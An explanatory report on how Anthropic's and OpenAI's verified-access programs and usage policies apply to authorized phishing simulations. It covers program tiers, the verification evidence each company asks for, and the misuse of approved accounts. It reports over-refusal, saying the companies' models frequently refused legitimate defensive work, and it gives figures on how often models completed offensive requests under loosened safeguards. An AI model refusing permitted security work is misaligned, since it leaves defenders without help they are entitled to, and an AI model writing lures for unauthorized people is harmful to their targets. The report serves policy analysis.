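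## Verified access for security testers at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI both let security professionals apply for looser safeguards on their models. Applicants have to prove who they are, which is better evidence than a claim in a prompt. But neither company's program pages mention phishing simulations, so testers have to work out from more general rules whether they may run one and whether approval would help.

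Both companies have reason to restrict phishing. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that it had banned a group of ChatGPT accounts that used its models to support phishing and seemed to serve Chinese intelligence interests. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025), at least one account was reportedly registered with an email address that also sent phishing messages.

### Anthropic's rules

The section on fraud and predatory practices in Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bans generating content for "phishing (including websites or domains that mimic legitimate webpages)". The section has no exemption for authorized tests.

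Another section, on breaking into computer systems, bans using social engineering to gain unauthorized access but allows security testing with the system owner's permission. When Anthropic added rules on compromising systems in 2025, it said it still supported work such as finding vulnerabilities with the owner's consent (*Usage policy update*, 2025). The exemption for security testing applies only to its own section. A third section, on surveillance, has its own exemption for authorized security research.

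Read literally, Anthropic's policy bans writing a phishing simulation. The ban specifically includes mimicking legitimate webpages, which a simulation's landing page often does. Anthropic exempted authorized work in two other sections of the policy, but not in the fraud section.

The other reading is that "phishing" here means the crime, since it appears in a list with scams and extortion. An employer that tests its own staff isn't defrauding them. Anthropic probably intends this reading, because it offers special access to red teams, which use phishing as a standard method. Still, a cautious company lawyer could reasonably conclude from the policy that the company shouldn't use Claude, Anthropic's model, to write its lures.

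Members of Anthropic's access program still have to follow the whole usage policy. The program loosens only "cyber safeguards", and Anthropic doesn't say whether those include its safeguards against phishing.

The policy also bans infringing intellectual property and impersonating real organizations to mislead people about where content came from. A company can agree to the use of its own name in a fake notice from its IT desk, but it can't authorize a copy of Microsoft's sign-in page, and trademark law on such copies is unsettled.

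### OpenAI's rules

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which took effect on 20 November, ban "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation" but don't use the word "phishing". Any phishing simulation involves some deceit. OpenAI can grant particular partners exceptions to its policies, but it doesn't list phishing tests as an example.

Members of OpenAI's access program also accept a Cyber Abuse Policy. In the terms for organizations, OpenAI lists social engineering and credential theft as abuse but exempts authorized security testing, including "red-team planning". The exemption applies only if the work doesn't enable real-world harm, target live systems without authorization or provide "actionable assistance for abuse".

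An employer-approved awareness campaign seems to fit this exemption. It is less clear whether a red team can ask for a finished lure and a page that collects passwords. Those requests go beyond planning, but the word "including" suggests that planning is only one example of what OpenAI allows.

OpenAI's help page for the program defines abuse more briefly as compromising an information system, which includes carrying out "dual-use" activities with malicious intent or without proper authorization. A campaign that discards passwords compromises no system, so it would probably be acceptable. The definition also covers exceeding the permission given, so the pump manufacturer's testers might break the policy by sending the mailbox notice on 30 March, after their permission had run out.

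OpenAI's extra terms for government users bar phishing and have no exemption for tests. Taken literally, they would stop the Justice Department from using this access to write another fake Thrift Savings Plan email. OpenAI may have meant only real attacks, since the same list includes sabotage and data theft.

For an ordinary awareness campaign, OpenAI's rules are somewhat more favorable than Anthropic's, because its exemption for authorized testing applies to the list that bans social engineering. But that exemption is in the terms for program members, so an employer outside the program has only the broad ban on deceit as guidance. Either company could remove most of the doubt by adding a sentence about authorized phishing simulations to its general policy.

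### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Since October 2026, Anthropic has offered three tiers of access, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Organizations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorized penetration testing, red teaming, imitating real attackers | Organizations, for up to 75 users | Two weeks, though reviews currently take longer |
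| Specialized | Authorized tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organizations, for up to 25 users | None, because Anthropic reviews each case with the US government |

The Red Team tier is for testing firms and in-house teams that mainly do offensive work, so it is the natural fit for phishing that forms part of a simulated attack. The Defense tier covers protective work. A routine awareness campaign doesn't clearly belong in any tier.

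Individuals need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organizations also give their legal name, address and business registration number.

A testing firm that wants Red Team access needs one public proof of its work, such as a testing accreditation or a recent credit for finding a software vulnerability. A smaller firm without such proof must have been registered for at least a year and have public information about its testing services. It also needs two testers with security certifications, plus a client reference, test report or statement of work from the past 12 months. The firm can black out confidential details in the report or statement.

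An in-house red team gives evidence of its employer's security program, along with the name of its leader and its approximate size. It also supplies certifications, published work or a redacted test report. It must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic asks government red teams for the same confirmation but doesn't list it among the items that testing firms should prepare.

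Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as an entry in a public registry, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or screenshot usually isn't enough. Such evidence is hard to forge because a criminal would struggle to get a fake firm accredited.

However, some of the evidence has little to do with phishing. Finding a flaw in a database doesn't show that a firm can choose a lure that won't upset exhausted nurses. A company that has responsibly run only phishing simulations for years may never have found a vulnerability.

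Members generally have to let Anthropic retain their data to check for misuse, and by default people may review conversations that its software flags. Some organizations are exempt. A tester who pastes in employees' names and jobs should check that the client agrees to Anthropic holding that information.

### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI's program, Daybreak, has two tiers. Blue is for defensive work such as investigating incidents and reviewing code. Red is for authorized penetration testing, red teaming and vulnerability research, and is available only to organizations.

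Individuals can apply for Blue if they are at least 18 and have an eligible paid plan. They verify their identity and protect their account with a physical security key. Organizations fill in a form and complete a "Know Your Business" check run by the identity-verification company Persona. OpenAI then decides whether the organization is suitable (OpenAI, *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*). Organizations need separate approval for Red.

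OpenAI may ask about an applicant's security capabilities and planned work, but unlike Anthropic, it doesn't publish a detailed list of the evidence it accepts. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much experience a Red organization had to show.

Blue may make little difference to a tester whose requests resemble attacks. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often the company's models completed advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or combining several software flaws into an attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, completed 1.5% of them with normal safeguards and 2.0% with Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialized model available through Red, completed 95.0%.

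These requests were far more technical than a request for a phishing email, and OpenAI gives no separate figure for phishing. An approved tester might find the model more willing to write lures, or might see no change. Blue also leaves the standard safeguards in place on some newer models, including GPT-6.2 Astra.

OpenAI monitors Red organizations closely, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Daybreak will expand to offer specialized cyber services*. Approval for either tier doesn't include "zero data retention", which customers must request separately if they don't want OpenAI to keep their data.

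### Work for clients

Consultancies and vendors run many simulations, and both companies have extra rules for these firms. A firm that Anthropic has approved to work on the firm's own systems needs a second approval before it can use that access for clients. It can apply to run a managed service, in which its staff use Claude and clients receive only finished work that the staff have reviewed. This could cover a consultant who writes ten lures for a client, but probably not a system that writes and sends thousands of emails without staff review.

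Anthropic also accepts applications for some defensive products whose customers can't direct the model, but not yet for products that let customers write their own prompts. So a vendor couldn't use its special access for a tool that writes whatever phishing email a customer describes.

OpenAI's ordinary Daybreak access doesn't cover security services for clients either. But approved partners can use the models for client work, including red teaming, according to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026). Safeguards can include a defined testing scope, logging and human oversight, and the partner keeps control of the model.

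OpenAI's *Daybreak Defense Network* describes 16 ways partners use the company's models, and none is phishing simulation. Even Proofpoint's entry describes a tool for investigating security incidents. SpecterOps, another partner, makes the phishing platform Phishmonger, but its published endorsement of GPT-5.6-Cyber is about research into software vulnerabilities.

### What approval establishes

| Fact about a simulation | Anthropic | OpenAI |
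|---|---|---|
| Who the applicant is | Checks identity | Checks identity |
| Whether the organization exists | Checks business details | Checks business details |
| Whether it has done security testing | Asks Red Team applicants for evidence | May ask about its capabilities |
| Whether someone authorized this test | In-house and government red teams confirm that they get approval for each test | Members agree to do only authorized work |
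| Who will receive the emails | Doesn't appear to ask | Doesn't appear to ask |
| Whether the imitated brand agreed | Doesn't appear to ask | Doesn't appear to ask |

The first three rows help show that an applicant is a real tester, but the fourth relies mostly on the applicant's word. A statement of work may prove that a client hired the firm last spring, but not that anyone approved the campaign the firm is preparing now. However, specialized applicants must show that they are authorized to test critical systems, and OpenAI's partners may have to work within a defined scope.

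Coalfire, the firm in the Iowa courthouse case, would probably have passed checks like these. Its client could have sincerely confirmed that it had authorized the test, even though the county hadn't agreed to it.

Anthropic's confirmation also covers only authority over systems, so an IT director could truthfully give it even if nobody in HR has seen a lure promising extra leave.

Both companies mainly approve accounts, so a tester can use the models for many campaigns without waiting for approval for each one. Checking every target list would take longer, and some clients wouldn't want to share theirs. A lighter check might be enough for large campaigns. Either company could ask the tester to have each recipient organization publish a DNS record, as Trend Micro did for its simulation service.

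Approval can still be strong evidence about the requester. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of authorized testers who want a lure have approved accounts, compared with 1% of criminals. Having an approved account then multiplies the odds that the person is an authorized tester by 30. Not having one lowers those odds by only about 30%, because most authorized testers don't have one either. A model therefore shouldn't treat an unapproved user as a likely criminal.

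### Who might not qualify

A consultant who applies as an individual can get only the lower tier at either company. Anthropic will not consider a new testing firm without public proof of its work for Red Team access until the firm has been registered for a year. Even an established firm must attest to controls such as background checks and organization-controlled devices, which may be expensive for a small business.

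Staff who run awareness training may have more trouble qualifying. A hospital's training officer might know a lot about phishing but have no penetration testing certificate. The hospital could apply for the Defense tier or Daybreak Blue, though neither company says this access would help with phishing lures.

An earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says the company may also refuse organizations it can't verify and is more cautious about those that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* says the company expected to reject some eligible applicants by mistake. Rejected applicants can try again after seven days.

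The wider objection is that two companies now have a lot of influence over which defenders get the best tools. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported in June that organizations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to one restricted model. Access has widened since then. OpenAI's *Daybreak for frontline defenders* mentions 2,000 approved organizations and says water utilities were offered free credits and Daybreak access after attacks on US water systems. That helps, but employers that run phishing simulations probably far outnumber the approved organizations.

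### Misuse of approved accounts

Someone could also steal an approved account, or a real tester could use one to attack a former employer. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* acknowledges that its checks won't prevent all misuse.

Both companies try to make verified access harder to misuse. Anthropic requires phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication for its Red Team tier and will extend this to the Defense tier on 15 December 2026. Without it, a criminal could phish a tester to get into their account. OpenAI can suspend members, and it treats false information on an organization's application as a breach of contract. If an organization breaks the program's terms and a third party wins money from OpenAI as a result, the organization generally has to cover the cost.

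These terms give an established consultancy good reason to comply, but they won't deter a criminal who has stolen its account. The companies then have to notice unusual activity on the account, which is one argument for retaining data. They could spot it more easily if they knew whom the tester had permission to target.

### Whether a phishing lure needs special access

The companies' main reasons for these programs concern software hacking. OpenAI says its safeguards also block legitimate defensive work, and it wants defenders to have powerful models before attackers use similar ones at scale. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were getting frequent refusals.

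Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that direct access to a model is the most dangerous kind, because a malicious person can steer it. Anthropic considers the risk much lower if people receive only a particular output, such as a software patch. This is a good argument for patches, but it applies poorly to phishing because the finished email is what a criminal wants. A phishing product would be safer if it sent the emails itself, and only to organizations that had agreed to receive them.

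Requiring verification for every lure would be excessive, since employers can already get routine ones from vendors' catalogues. OpenAI seems to have wanted to keep its program small, at least at first. In *Cyber Safety*, written during the program's pilot, the company said its goal was for very few users to need it.

Verification makes more sense for a red team that wants hundreds of personalized emails and a page that captures passwords. A professional team is also more likely than a hospital's training officer to have the credentials needed for verification.
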